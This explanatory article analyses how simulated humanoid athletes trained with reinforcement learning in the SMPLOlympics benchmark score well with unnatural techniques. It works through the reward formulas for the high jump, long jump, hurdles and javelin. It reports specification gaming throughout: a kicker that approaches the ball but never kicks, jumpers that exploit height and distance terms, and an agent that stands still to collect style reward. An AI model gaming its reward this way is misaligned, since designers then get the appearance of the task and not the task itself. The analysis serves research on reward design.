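# Simulated humanoid sports and the unnatural techniques that trained agents adopt

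## The simulated athlete, its reward and its training

A simulated humanoid is a jointed, human-shaped body inside a physics simulator, a program that computes how the parts of the body move under gravity, contact and the torques (turning forces) at its joints. Researchers in computer animation and robotics train such bodies to clear a high-jump bar, throw a javelin, take a penalty kick or return a table-tennis ball. Some want animation, some want controllers for robots, and many also want a hard test for learning algorithms with results that are easy to measure. A neural network, rather than a script, controls the joints. A formula scores progress at the sport, and an algorithm adjusts the network over a great many attempts to raise the score.

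Athletes trained in this way often score well with movements that nobody who knows the sport would recognise as a way to perform it. How often this happens depends on what the formula rewards, what ends an attempt, how strong the joints are, and whether training uses recordings of real people. *SMPLOlympics* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses one family of bodies, one simulator and one set of training settings across a range of sports, so that results from different methods can be compared.

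### The training loop

Training repeats the same cycle many times a second. The simulator supplies the state, which includes the body's posture and velocities (proprioception) and whatever else the sport requires, such as the position of the bar or the speed of the ball. The policy, the trained network, turns the state into an action. The simulator then advances the body and the objects around it by a short time step, and a reward function computes a number from the result.

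An action in these systems is usually a list of target angles, one for each axis of each joint. A proportional-derivative controller at each joint works like a damped spring. It applies a torque towards the target that grows with the remaining gap, and it brakes the joint in proportion to its speed. A target far from the current angle would therefore produce a large torque, but the simulator caps the torque at a limit the designers set.

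Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, write the aim of training as the expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the length of one attempt (an episode), and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The full version used by Luo and colleagues also averages over the goals that the body may face, such as different target positions. They set $\gamma$ to 0.99. At their thirty control steps a second, a reward one second away counts for 74 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward five seconds away for 22 per cent. A long run-up that is rewarded only at the end is therefore at a disadvantage against anything rewarded immediately.

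A termination rule can also end episodes early. In most of their tasks, Peng and colleagues end the episode when any part of the body except the feet touches the ground. Where the rewards are positive, the agent then misses all the reward it would have received in the remaining steps, so the rule works as a penalty even though the reward doesn't include one. Peng and colleagues switch the rule off for rolling and for getting up after a fall, because these tasks require other parts of the body to touch the ground.

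### What PPO optimises

The standard algorithm for this work is proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). For each number in the action, the policy gives the centre of a bell curve, and the actual value is drawn at random from that curve. This randomness is what leads the body to try new movements. A second network, the value function, estimates how much reward usually follows from a given state. After a batch of attempts, the algorithm subtracts this estimate from the reward that followed each action to get the action's advantage, $\hat{A}_t$. Training should make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

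The difficulty is how far to go on the evidence of one batch. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of an action under the updated policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the value also used in SMPLOlympics, the objective gives no incentive to make a good action more than 20 per cent likelier than before. Taking the minimum ensures that changes that make the objective worse still count in full. Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The clipped version averaged 0.82. Without the clip, the same objective averaged −0.39, worse than random, mostly because of a very bad result on one task.

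PPO is a local search that starts from random movements and gradually strengthens those that earn reward. It may never find by chance a technique that works only when the run-up, the take-off and the position in the air all fit together, while a cruder movement that earns a little reward from the start gets refined for as long as training lasts. Designers can help with a curriculum, which begins with an easy version of the task, such as a low bar, and makes it harder in steps. A curriculum changes which movements the search finds first, but it does not add a preference for any style of movement.

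### What the reward leaves out

PPO evaluates a movement only by the rewards that follow it. If two ways of moving produce the same return, training has no basis for favoring either, however different they look to a spectator.

The fencing reward in SMPLOlympics is the sum of only four terms: 0.1 times a reward for facing the opponent, 0.1 times a reward for moving towards the opponent, 0.6 times a reward for bringing the tip of the sword close to a target on the opponent's body, and a full point for touching the target with enough force. The episode ends if either fencer falls or leaves a strip 14 metres long and 2 metres wide. No term covers stance, footwork or blade handling, and nothing is deducted for taking a hit. Effort is not penalised either, so a violent lunge loses no more reward than an efficient one. Any sensible-looking fencing must therefore come from the physics, the opponent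 (a second policy in training) or human motion data.

A reward formula cannot express everything its designer wants, which leaves room for specification gaming: scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designer did not intend. The project page of *HumanoidOlympics*, the later name of SMPLOlympics, gives an example. The reward for a penalty kick includes a term for moving closer to the ball, which the designers meant as a step towards kicking it. A policy trained with PPO alone exploited that term and did not learn to kick.

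The term "gaming" fits some odd techniques better than others. An agent that collects reward for approaching the ball but never kicks it has plainly failed at the task. Clearing the bar in a bizarre posture does what the task reward describes, so it counts as gaming only if the designers also wanted a human-looking jump. Luo and colleagues did, since they present the collection as a route to behaviour that is both human-like and effective.

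### The SMPLOlympics test bed

Luo and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Nvidia released *SMPLOlympics*, a collection of simulated sports, in June 2024. Earlier projects had each built a single sport with its own body, simulator and algorithm, which made their results hard to compare. *SMPLOlympics* covers golf, javelin, high jump, long jump and hurdling as individual events, and table tennis, tennis, fencing, boxing, soccer and basketball as contests. Because a contest has no simple score, it also includes smaller tasks with a clear outcome, such as returning machine-served balls, taking a penalty or shooting a free throw.

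The body follows SMPL, a digital model of the human figure that is standard in computer vision and graphics. It has 24 joints, of which 23 have motors. Each motorized joint turns about three axes, including the knees and elbows, which in a person work mostly as hinges. An action is therefore a list of 69 numbers. The javelin and basketball tasks need a grip, so they use SMPL-X, a version with articulated fingers, 52 joints (51 with motors) and 153 numbers per action. In the racket sports, golf and fencing, the implement replaces the right hand, so the policy never has to learn to hold it. The reason for choosing SMPL is practical. Large archives of motion capture already exist in this format, and existing software can estimate SMPL poses from ordinary video, so human recordings fit the simulated body without conversion.

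Every joint can exert a torque of up to 500 newton-metres, enough to hold 51 kilograms at the end of a one-metre arm. This limit prevents absurd forces but does little to make the athlete humanlike. It is the same for the wrist as for the hip, whereas people's strength differs greatly from joint to joint.

The policy acts 30 times a second, and the simulator, Nvidia's Isaac Gym, computes the physics 60 times a second. In the original AMP experiments, Peng and colleagues also let the policy act 30 times a second but computed the physics 1,200 times a second. At 60 steps a second, a ball moving at 30 metres a second travels half a metre between steps, so the simulator approximates a brief contact with a racket fairly coarsely. Luo and colleagues do not test whether shorter steps would change the techniques their policies find.

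Each policy trains on about a billion samples. If a sample is one control step, that is a little over a year of continuous practice. A single graphics card completes it in one to three days by simulating many copies of the body at once. Each policy is then evaluated on 1,000 trials. The settings are the same for every sport, so a method's good result in golf, for example, cannot come from tuning them for golf. The reward formulas do differ between sports, and their designers call them far from optimal.

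Under its later name, *HumanoidOlympics*, the collection also supports two real robot designs, the Unitree H1 and G1. Its page lists 200 physics steps and 50 control steps per second for these robots, with joint and torque limits taken from earlier work on moving policies from simulation to hardware.

### Four ways to train the same athlete

Luo and colleagues compare four methods. All of them optimise with PPO, but they differ in whether, and at what stage, they use human motion in training. The method called "PPO" uses PPO alone, so the policy sets the 69 joint targets directly, the task reward is the only reward, and training uses no human recordings.

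AMP, short for adversarial motion priors, adds a second reward for style. Peng and colleagues started from the observation that nobody has a good formula for natural movement. Designers had tried rewards for symmetry, stability or low effort, but these often need careful balancing, which a designer may have to repeat for each task. Others had made the body track a recorded clip frame by frame, and then needed some mechanism to pick the right clip at each moment. AMP uses a discriminator instead, a network that takes two successive moments of movement and outputs a score. Its inputs are the velocity of the pelvis, the rotation and speed of each joint, and the positions of hands and feet. Training pushes the score towards 1 for moments from human clips and towards −1 for moments from the policy. The style reward follows from the score $D$:

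$$r^S = \max\left[0,\ 1 - 0.25\,(D-1)^2\right]$$

A movement that the discriminator scores as fully human ($D = 1$) earns 1, an undecided score of 0 earns 0.75, and a clear failure ($D = -1$) earns nothing. The total reward is a weighted sum of the task reward $r^G$ and the style reward:

$$r = 0.5\,r^G + 0.5\,r^S$$

The policy and the discriminator train together. As the policy's movements come to resemble the clips, the discriminator has to find subtler differences, which the policy then has to remove. Because this kind of adversarial training is prone to instability, Peng and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the discriminator's output from changing too sharply around the human data.

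Some consequences follow from the formulas alone. The discriminator receives no information about the task, so a realistic stroke that misses the ball scores as well as one that returns it. The rewards are added together, so a body that stands realistically can collect up to half a point per step without attempting the sport. Equal weights also don't give the two rewards equal influence, because the rewards differ in size. In hurdling, the task reward is the distance gained in one step, about 0.3 for a runner at 9 metres a second. Weighting reduces this to 0.15, while style can contribute up to 0.5. In tennis, the reward after a hit is between 1 and 2, so the task can outweigh style even with the same weights.

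The results also depend heavily on the motion clips. For running and jumping events, Luo and colleagues took locomotion recordings from AMASS, a large archive of motion capture, because pose estimation from broadcast video failed when the athlete and camera both moved fast. For golf, tennis, table tennis and penalty kicks, they used internet video. TRAM software estimated the athlete's pose and path, and a separate policy then imitated the estimate inside the simulator to filter out physically impossible movements.

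PULSE takes a different route. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Humanoid Motion Representations for Physics-Based Control*, set out to compress a wide range of human motor skill into a small space of commands that any later task could reuse. They built it in stages:

1. They trained an imitator, a policy that receives the next frame of a recording and drives the simulated body to match it. After they had removed corrupted recordings and changed the training schedule, it could follow every remaining sequence in their AMASS training set.
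2. They distilled the imitator into an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the body's state and the next recorded frame and produces a latent code of 32 numbers. The decoder takes the body's state and the code and produces the joint targets. During this stage the new networks control the body, and the imitator supplies the action it would have taken in each state, as a correction.
3. Alongside these they trained a prior, a network that predicts the likely codes from the body's state alone. A standing body and a body in mid-somersault call for different commands, and the prior captures that difference.
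4. For a new task they dropped the encoder and froze the decoder and the prior. PPO then trains a fresh policy whose action is a code, with the task reward as its only reward.

The new policy does not choose the code from scratch. It outputs a residual, a correction that the system adds to the prior's mean $\mu^p$ before decoding:

$$a_t = \mathcal{D}\left(\pi_{\text{task}}(s_t) + \mu^p_t\right)$$

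Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the decoder, not AMP's discriminator. If the policy outputs zeros, the body makes the movement that typically follows its current posture under the prior. Luo's doctoral thesis, *Learning Universal Humanoid Control* (2025), compares such a prior to the instinct to walk that young animals have at birth.

The biggest difference is in exploration. Plain PPO explores by randomly varying 69 joint targets, and most of these variations make the body tremble or fall. Randomly varying the latent code produces stretches of coherent human movement, such as a step, a crouch or a swing of the arm, so the search for a technique begins with movements people make. The public PULSE model did not fit the body with fingers, so Luo and colleagues trained their own, with 48 latent numbers instead of 32.

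In the fourth method, PULSE+AMP, the policy acts through the PULSE decoder and also receives the AMP style reward, with the same equal weights. PULSE supplies general human movement, and the discriminator can steer it towards the strokes of a particular sport. The experiments leave this combination out of the track and field events, where the only clips for the discriminator came from AMASS, on which PULSE had already trained.

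| Method | Policy's output (body without fingers) | Spread of random variation | Weight of task and style reward | Where human motion enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 69 joint targets | 0.05 | 1 and 0 | Nowhere |
| AMP | 69 joint targets | 0.05 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Style reward |
| PULSE | 32 latent numbers | 0.3 | 1 and 0 | Frozen decoder and prior |
| PULSE+AMP | 32 latent numbers | 0.3 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Decoder, prior and style reward |

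AMP and PULSE are both motion priors, but AMP changes the reward, while PULSE changes which movements are easy for the policy to reach. Under AMP, a strange movement is as easy to perform as it was under PPO, but it forgoes up to half a point per step, so it is worthwhile only when it gains more than that from the sport's reward. Under PULSE, a strange movement loses no reward, but the policy has to find a series of codes from which the decoder, built to reproduce human recordings, will produce it.

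That makes unnatural motion harder to produce but does not rule it out. Peng and colleagues had raised this objection to earlier latent spaces in 2021. Since such a space enforces realism only indirectly, a task policy can still pick codes that yield unnatural motion, and no term in the reward penalizes it. In response, Luo and colleagues report experiments in which codes drawn at random from their prior led to long, stable and human-like movement, and policies trained on top of it solved tasks in a human-like way without a discriminator. Their tests were mainly locomotion, striking a target, and following a headset and hand controllers, but a competitive sport pushes a policy much harder towards the edges of the space. More recently, *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control* (2026) criticized PULSE as one of several methods whose training objective can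 lose information and make random sampling less reliable. The basic approach is still in use. *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (2026) also distils an imitator into a latent space and then discards the encoder that reads the recordings.

### Judging the result by eye

The scores in SMPLOlympics measure success at the sport: the share of trials that a policy completes, the distance of a jump or throw, the number of hits in a rally, and the gap between a ball's landing point and its target. None of them measures how human the movement looks. Luo and colleagues illustrate this with still images and videos, and describe policies as "inhuman", "unnatural" or "human-like". They report no ratings from independent viewers and do not measure the distance from motion capture, although later work on soccer skills does measure likeness to human motion.

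The paper argues that people can easily judge a body so like their own. That seems right for the crudest cases, such as seeing that a golfer should not use the pelvis. But viewers could disagree about finer comparisons, such as whether PULSE+AMP plays a more convincing forehand than PULSE, and the viewers here include several of PULSE's inventors.

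## High jump, long jump, hurdles and javelin in SMPLOlympics

The track and field events show how far PPO, AMP and PULSE diverge on the same task. The table gives the results that *SMPLOlympics* reports, with the world records that the paper lists for comparison. (The javelin record dates from 1984, before athletics changed the design of the javelin.)

| Event and measure | PPO | AMP | PULSE | World record |
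|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long jump, success | 53.6% | 0% | 100% | |
| Long jump, distance | 19.42 m | – | 5.105 m | 8.95 m |
| High jump, success with bar at 1 m | 100% | 0% | 100% | |
| High jump, "height" with bar at 1 m | 4.08 m | – | 2.01 m | 2.45 m |
| High jump, success with bar at 1.5 m | 100% | 0% | 100% | |
| High jump, "height" with bar at 1.5 m | 4.11 m | – | 1.98 m | 2.45 m |
| Hurdles, success | 57.6% | 0% | 100% | |
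| Hurdles, distance | 108.9 m | 13.24 m | 122.1 m | |
| Hurdles, time | 11.22 s | – | 17.76 s | 12.8 s |
| Javelin, success | 100% | 0.31% | 100% | |
| Javelin, distance | 44.5 m | 2.03 m | 9.63 m | 104.8 m |

PPO beat the records in the long jump and the hurdles, with movements that Luo and colleagues call unnatural. PULSE completed every trial with human-like movement but fell far short of the records. AMP failed almost every time.

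Some of these numbers do not measure what the records measure. The paper explains average distance only as how far "an agent or object travels", and it does not define "height". In the long jump, the distance must start at the jump line, because PULSE's 5.1 metres is much less than the 20-metre runway. In the hurdles, it starts at the start line and continues past the finish, since PULSE averages 122 metres in a 110-metre race. The high-jump record of 2.45 metres is the height of a bar, whereas PPO reached 4.08 metres over a bar set at 1 metre. "Height" most likely means the highest point reached by the pelvis, the usual reference point for a simulated body's position. The highest bar in training was 2 metres, so no experiment shows a body clearing a record bar, although a pelvis at 4 metres would very probably pass over one.

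### What the high-jump formula rewards

The body starts 20 metres in front of the bar and 6 metres to one side of it. Its goal is a point 2 metres beyond the bar. Let $d_t$ be the distance from the body to that point at step $t$, $x_t$ the distance it has advanced towards the bar and beyond, and $z_t$ its height, all in metres. The reward is then

$$r_t = \mathrm{clip}(d_{t-1} - d_t,\ 0,\ 1) + \begin{cases} z_t & \text{if } 19.5 < x_t < 20.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

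The first term of the high jump reward is for progress towards the goal point. The second adds the body's height at every time step it is inside a one-metre-deep strip centred on the bar. An episode ends if the body touches the bar, fails to go over it, falls before the jump or leaves the run-up area.

Without discounting, both totals are easy to work out. The start is $\sqrt{22^2 + 6^2} \approx 22.8$ metres from the goal, so a body that never turns back can collect at most about 22.8 points for progress, at any speed. The height total depends on how long the body stays in the strip. At 30 control steps a second, a body that crosses at $v$ metres a second spends $30/v$ steps there. With an average height of $h$ metres, it earns

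$$\frac{30\,h}{v}$$

A crossing at 2 metres a second and 4 metres high takes 15 simulation steps and earns 60 points. A running leap at 7 metres a second and 2 metres high takes about four steps and earns about 9. The slow crossing is physically possible because a body that peaks at 4.1 metres stays within about 30 centimetres of that height for half a second.

Real high jumpers come between these two cases. *Differences in run-up, take-off, and flight characteristics* (Nicholson, Epro and colleagues, 2024) analyses seven athletes filmed in the men's final at the 2018 World Indoor Championships, at bar heights that averaged 2.25 metres. In their successful jumps, these men left the ground with a horizontal speed of 4.30 metres a second, but only 2.67 metres a second of that was towards the bar, because they were also moving along it. At that speed, with the pelvis around 2.25 metres up, the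 formula would give them about 25 points. It would therefore reward good human technique reasonably well, but it gives more than twice as many points for a slow crossing at 4 metres.

Clearing the bar earns no direct reward, but hitting it loses the last 2 points of progress and the height reward from the second half of the strip, which creates a strong incentive to avoid contact. Once the body is high enough to clear the bar, extra height still adds reward. This encourages a PPO policy to rise 4 metres over a 1-metre bar, which an athlete would have no reason to do. The results in the table fit this account, since PPO's height hardly changes when the bar goes from 1 metre to 1.5, and neither does PULSE's.

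Discounting reduces the totals but keeps them in the same order. At the start of a run-up at 7 metres a second, points earned in the strip count for about 42 per cent of their undiscounted value. The slow, high crossing then yields about 23 points and the running leap about 3.5. Luo and colleagues do not report how fast the PPO body crossed the bar, so the 2 metres a second used here is only illustrative, but the incentive to go higher remains at any crossing speed.

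The formula can also reward behaviour other than jumping. Because the progress term never falls below zero, a body could run back five metres without penalty and then be rewarded for covering the same five metres again. It could also stop just in front of the bar, inside the strip, where a standing pelvis at about 0.95 metres would collect 28.5 points a second. Two seconds there would score nearly as much as the 4-metre jump. The rule against failing to go over the bar presumably prevents this, although the paper does not specify how soon it takes effect. The agent trained with PPO cleared the bar in every trial, so it settled on neither behaviour.

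### The take-off a four-metre jump requires

The height of a jump determines the upward speed at take-off. If the pelvis rises from $h_0$ to $h_1$ under gravity $g$, then

$$v_z = \sqrt{2g\,(h_1 - h_0)}$$

A rise from 0.95 metres to 4.08 metres requires a vertical take-off speed of 7.8 metres per second. A jumper takes off at full stretch, so the pelvis may start higher, but even from 1.3 metres the required speed would be 7.4 metres per second. If "height" instead meant the highest point of the body, and a raised hand was at 2.2 metres before take-off, the required speed would still be 6.1 metres per second.

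The finalists measured by Nicholson and colleagues took off with a vertical speed of 4.62 metres a second, enough to raise the centre of mass by 1.09 metres. PPO's jump therefore needs nearly three times as much energy for upward motion, relative to body weight. Athletes get much of this energy from the run-up. The finalists reached take-off with a horizontal speed of 7.67 metres a second and lost 44 per cent of it during a single ground contact of 0.17 seconds. Even turning all of that speed into upward motion would give slightly less than the 7.8 metres a second that PPO's jump needs. The simulated joints must either drive a faster run-up or add a lot of energy at take-off.

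Upward speed also matters in real competition. According to the review *Can Current Metrics Characterise or Differentiate Between Elite Track and Field Athletes*, medallists in both the men's and the women's high jump left the ground with more upward speed than the athletes they beat. PPO increases this speed too, but far beyond human limits. The generous torque limit, 500 newton-metres even at the ankle, is a likely cause, but Luo and colleagues do not repeat the jump with weaker joints on the same body. *HumanoidOlympics* shows PPO policies doing the high jump and the hurdles on a Unitree H1 robot with the robot's own torque limits, but gives no scores.

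PULSE controls a body with the same joints as PPO and receives the same reward, yet it reaches only 2.01 metres. Reaching that height from a start of 0.95 metres takes an upward speed of about 4.6 metres a second, almost exactly what the finalists produced. The close match is partly luck, since a start of 1.3 metres would require only 3.7 metres a second. Still, the strength available to PULSE cannot explain why it jumps lower than PPO. Its frozen decoder made PPO's extreme take-off either impossible or too hard to find during training.

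### A long jump that earns reward at every step

The long-jump body has a 20-metre runway and a goal 10 metres beyond the jump line. On the runway, it earns its progress plus 0.01 times its speed. Past the line, where $x_t > 20$, the reward becomes

$$r_t = \text{progress} + 0.01\,v_t + 0.1\,z_t + 30\,(x_t - 20)$$

The last term outweighs everything else. At 9 metres a second, the whole run-up earns about 26 points, 20 for progress and 6 for speed. The last term alone gives 30 points for a single timestep with the body one metre past the line, and 150 for a timestep at five metres. A body 2 metres up gains about 0.2 points per timestep for height, so height matters only because a higher jump lasts longer and travels further.

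The reward counts the distance again at every step of the flight, so for a flight of $D$ metres lasting $T$ seconds, the last term adds up to roughly $450\,D\,T$ before discounting. A world-record jump of 8.95 metres lasting 0.9 seconds would earn about 3,600 points, while one of 19.42 metres lasting 1.8 seconds would earn about 15,700. This makes the longer jump worth attempting even if it often fails, which fits PPO's success rate of 53.6 per cent. With these figures, a policy that made the longer jump at that rate and earned nothing on its other attempts would still average more than twice the reward of one that matched the world record every time.

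The formula does not require the body to be in the air, so it continues to add reward after landing. Standing at 8.95 metres for one second would earn about 8,000 points, more than twice what the flight earned. A termination rule ends the episode when the body falls or runs off the track. Dropping into the sand on landing, as human jumpers do, would probably trigger this rule and lose all later reward, so the simulated jumper has a strong reason to land on its feet.

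Running straight across the line would earn as much as jumping under the reward formula alone. Luo and colleagues require the feet to stay behind the line before the jump, but do not describe how the simulator enforces this. AMP's results suggest that the simulator does enforce it. The humanoid trained with AMP often walked slowly to the line, and it would have earned far more by walking on, if that had been allowed, than it ever did by standing still.

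PPO's average of 19.42 metres is more than twice the world record. A body would have to take off at about 13.5 metres a second to cover that distance in one flight, even at the best possible angle. At the 2017 World Championships, the men's long-jump finalists reached 9.91 to 10.82 metres a second in the last few steps of the run-up, according to the *Biomechanical report for the IAAF World Championships London 2017 long jump men's*. PULSE's 5.1 metres is well within human range. Luo and colleagues attribute this modest distance to the absence of expert long-jump recordings in AMASS.

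### Hurdling for distance, throwing against a clock

The hurdling reward is the distance gained towards the finish at each step. The track has ten hurdles, each 1.067 metres high, with the first 13.72 metres from the start and the rest at intervals of 9.14 metres. The episode ends if the humanoid falls or runs off the track. Human hurdlers rise as little as possible and return quickly to running, but the reward does not require this, and the humanoid trained with PPO bounces energetically over each hurdle.

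Only the discount factor rewards speed, because without it every finisher would earn the same 110 points. At PPO's average speed of 9.8 metres a second, the discounted total from the start line is about 32, compared with about 21 at PULSE's 6.2 metres a second. Discounting also reduces the effect of late falls on that total, so a PPO runner that falls at the last hurdle, 96 metres into the race, loses only about 2 per cent of it. Training still discourages falling to some extent, because PPO also learns from rewards counted from later points in the race, where a fall matters more.

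The results suggest that many of the falls came late. If PPO's successful runs averaged between 110 and 122 metres, its failed runs must have averaged between 91 and 107 to give the overall average of 108.9. Luo and colleagues call PULSE's time of 17.76 seconds competitive by human standards, which is generous for a time nearly five seconds slower than the record. However, PULSE finished every race, compared with fewer than six in ten for PPO.

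In the javelin, the reward changes with a timer:

- Up to 0.6 seconds, 90 per cent of the weight goes to keeping the right hand near the javelin and 10 per cent to keeping the javelin steady, pointing forwards and tilted 30 degrees upwards.
- From 0.6 to 1.2 seconds, the main term, with a weight of 0.9, rewards throwing the javelin further. A small term with a weight of 0.05 rewards the body for staying in place, and another of the same size penalises it for holding on.
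- After 1.2 seconds, distance keeps its weight of 0.9, and steadiness in flight receives the remaining 0.1.

The episode ends if the javelin strays too far from the hand or from its default pose before the flying stage, or if it is too close to the hand during the flying stage. Without this schedule, an agent with many separate finger joints could drop the javelin before learning anything about throwing. But the schedule leaves only 36 control steps for gripping and throwing, which is not enough time for a human thrower's run-up. Even with human-like arm movement, the result would be a standing throw or something close to it.

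The PPO agent threw the javelin 44.5 metres using what Luo and colleagues call inhuman strategies, while PULSE's throw looked human but reached only 9.63 metres. Johannes Vetter won the 2017 world title with 89.89 metres, according to the *Biomechanical report for the IAAF World Championships London 2017 javelin throw men's*. If air resistance and lift are ignored and the release height is assumed to be 1.7 metres, PPO's throw needs a release speed of at least 20 metres a second and PULSE's only about 9. PULSE also learned to jump to gain momentum, according to *HumanoidOlympics*. The reward term for staying in place did little to prevent this, because jumping could lower the reward by at most 0.05 points a step for just over half a second.

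PULSE is much further from human performance in the javelin than in the jumps. Luo and colleagues say that PULSE lacks the specific skills for long throws. The short timer and the separate decoder trained for the body with fingers could also have contributed, but the experiments do not separate these causes.

### Why AMP stands still

AMP's style reward did not produce a more human version of PPO's jumps. According to the *SMPLOlympics* project page, the body trained with AMP stands still in the high jump, the long jump and the hurdles. In the paper's more detailed account, the body often walks slowly to the line in the long jump without leaping, and in the hurdles it stops before the first obstacle, after an average of 13.24 metres.

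Luo and colleagues explain that when a task is too hard, the policy collects the style reward through some simple motion such as standing. The high-jump rewards support this explanation. The policy can collect the style reward at every step of the episode, but it is normally rewarded only once for each metre of progress. After weighting, a complete run to the high-jump goal earns 11.4 points for progress. A standing body with a perfect style score earns as much in 23 steps, which take less than a second.

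But this does not explain why the body stops running. Running like a human would earn both style and progress rewards, and the clips for these events were recordings of locomotion. The obstacle makes the difference, because a failed attempt there ends the episode and the agent gets no more style reward.

Suppose that the hurdler has just reached the first hurdle and that its style is perfect whether it stands or runs. In a long episode, standing there is worth

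$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} 0.5 \times 0.99^k = 50$$

Running on at 9 metres a second would earn the same style reward plus 0.15 points a step for progress, which adds about 14 points after discounting. If a fall at this hurdle meant losing everything, jumping would be worth trying only if the agent succeeded more than $50/64$ of the time, or about 78 per cent. Nine more hurdles and any loss of style in the air would raise that threshold further. Early in training, an agent that has never jumped would succeed far less often, so its safest course is to stop. The AMP agent stops half a metre short of the hurdle.

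The long jump is harder to explain in this way. After weighting, one timestep with the body a metre past the line earns 15 points from the distance term, 30 times the largest possible style reward. Even leaning forward until the pelvis is 10 centimetres past the line would earn 1.5 points a timestep. Style rewards could not make up for losing these points, so AMP probably either never found them or had its first attempts cut off by a termination rule. The problem is exploration more than the balance of the two rewards.

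The content of the clips also matters. When Peng and colleagues used AMP to train a simulated body to cross an obstacle course, their recordings included running, jumping and rolling, so the discriminator had examples of the movements the task needed. They also started training episodes in poses taken at random from the clips, which can place a body in the middle of a jump before it has learned to take off. The locomotion clips in *SMPLOlympics*, by contrast, contained no example of a high jump, and a discriminator trained on them would tend to give a low score to a body lying across a bar in mid-air. AMP's failure here is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform with recordings of high jumpers.

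The javelin does not clearly provide such a test because the sources disagree about its training data. The paper says that all four track and field events used locomotion clips from AMASS. The project page, *HumanoidOlympics*, says that AMP had throwing motion from videos and still failed, because it swung the arm to earn the style reward without making the throw. If the project page is right, suitable clips alone are not enough.

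### PULSE and the Fosbury flop

The PULSE body cleared the bar with a Fosbury flop, the technique that almost all elite high jumpers now use. The jumper turns during take-off and crosses the bar face up with the back arched. Debbie Brill and Dick Fosbury developed it independently in the mid-1960s, according to *A.V. Hill, athletic records and the birth of exercise physiology*. Four decades earlier, the physiologist A.V. Hill had pointed out the mechanical advantage of such contortions. A body can pass over a bar piece by piece, as a rope runs over a pulley, while its centre of gravity stays below it, so the jumper can clear a higher bar with the same take-off.

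The reward has no term for the flop, and Luo and colleagues were surprised to see it. They suggest PULSE probably drew on breakdance skills from AMASS. Breakdancers arch their backs and support themselves in unusual positions, so a decoder trained on such clips could plausibly produce a laid-back posture that a decoder trained only on walking and running could not. This is still a guess, because the paper doesn't report retraining PULSE without the breakdance clips to check whether the flop disappears. It also gives only one result for each method, so it doesn't show how often a new training run would find the same technique.

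Hill's advantage does not explain the flop at the heights in the table, because the humanoid controlled by PULSE raised its pelvis to about 2 metres, half a metre above the 1.5-metre bar. But the training bars went up to 2 metres, where the same jump would leave the pelvis almost no room. Arching the body would help at that height, and the policy could have kept the posture for lower bars. Luo and colleagues give no success rate for the 2-metre bar.

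The reward's height term may also have favoured a main feature of the flop, its raised hips, although the designers never asked for a flop. If $z_t$ is the height of the pelvis, the formula rewards lifting the pelvis relative to the rest of the body. The arched back in a flop raises the hips above the head and feet, so for the same path of the centre of mass, a flop earns more than a posture with the hips hanging low. The termination rule also allowed a flop, which naturally ends on the back, because the rule in the main text concerns falls before the jump.

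PPO had the same reward, bars and landing rule as PULSE, but it did not find the flop. It took off with an upward speed of nearly 8 metres a second, so it had little to gain from arranging its body carefully around the bar. PULSE had much less height to spare, and its search was also more likely to try a coordinated turn and arch.

### What the curriculum made reachable

PULSE needed a curriculum for the harder events. In the high jump, training used bars at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 metres. In the hurdles, the simulator picked a new height for each hurdle in every episode, anywhere from zero to 1.167 metres, 10 centimetres above race height. Luo and colleagues then trained PULSE policies without these easier versions:

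| PULSE training | High jump, bar at 1 m | High jump, bar at 1.5 m | Hurdles, success | Hurdles, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without curriculum | 100% | 0% | 0% | 13.65 m |
| With curriculum | 100% | 100% | 100% | 122.1 m |

SMPLOlympics explains that a policy facing high obstacles cannot obtain any reward and becomes stuck in a local minimum, a habit that no small change improves. Taken literally, that overstates the problem, because the run-up earns reward too. A high jumper that runs into the bar has already collected 20.8 of its 22.8 points for progress. But it never receives the reward for going over, and slightly better attempts that still hit the bar earn little more than bad ones. The hurdler trained without a curriculum stopped an average of 7 centimetres short of the first hurdle, so it evidently learned to run but not to jump.

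Random hurdle heights solve this by making some first hurdles very low. About a quarter of them are under 30 centimetres, low enough for a running stride to clear or nearly clear. The body then receives reward past the hurdle, and training can extend the same movement to higher hurdles. In the high jump, training worked without lower bars, perhaps because the 1-metre bar is only about as high as a standing body's pelvis.

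The human motion in PULSE was therefore not enough to produce either the hurdling or the 1.5-metre jump. Luo and colleagues ran this comparison only with PULSE, so it does not show whether PPO would also have stopped at the first hurdle or, with its much stronger jumps, cleared it without a curriculum.

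## High jump with human strength limits and competition rules

In *Discovering Diverse Athletic Jumping Strategies* (2021), published three years before SMPLOlympics, Yin, Yang and colleagues required simulated high jumpers to take off from one leg, gave them leg joints about as strong as an athlete's, and did not reward height in itself. Five of the eight techniques that emerged are forms of jumps people have used in competition. The best jumper cleared a bar at 2.00 metres, whereas the PPO-trained body in SMPLOlympics rose to about 4 metres over a bar at 1 metre.

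The project came from computer animation. Yin and colleagues mainly wanted a system that would find many different ways over the bar without recordings of anybody high-jumping. They also wanted the jumps to look natural, so they added a model of human poses. The study therefore combines several possible remedies for odd technique: stricter rules, human strength limits, a reward for success only, and human motion data. One test removes only the pose model, which gives some idea of how well the other remedies work without it.

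### A bar that reaches the ground

The simulated bar extends down to the ground as a wall, so the body cannot slide underneath. With an ordinary bar, the designers would need a separate rule to count that as a failure. Each part of the body has to be above the height of the bar when it crosses, or it hits the wall.

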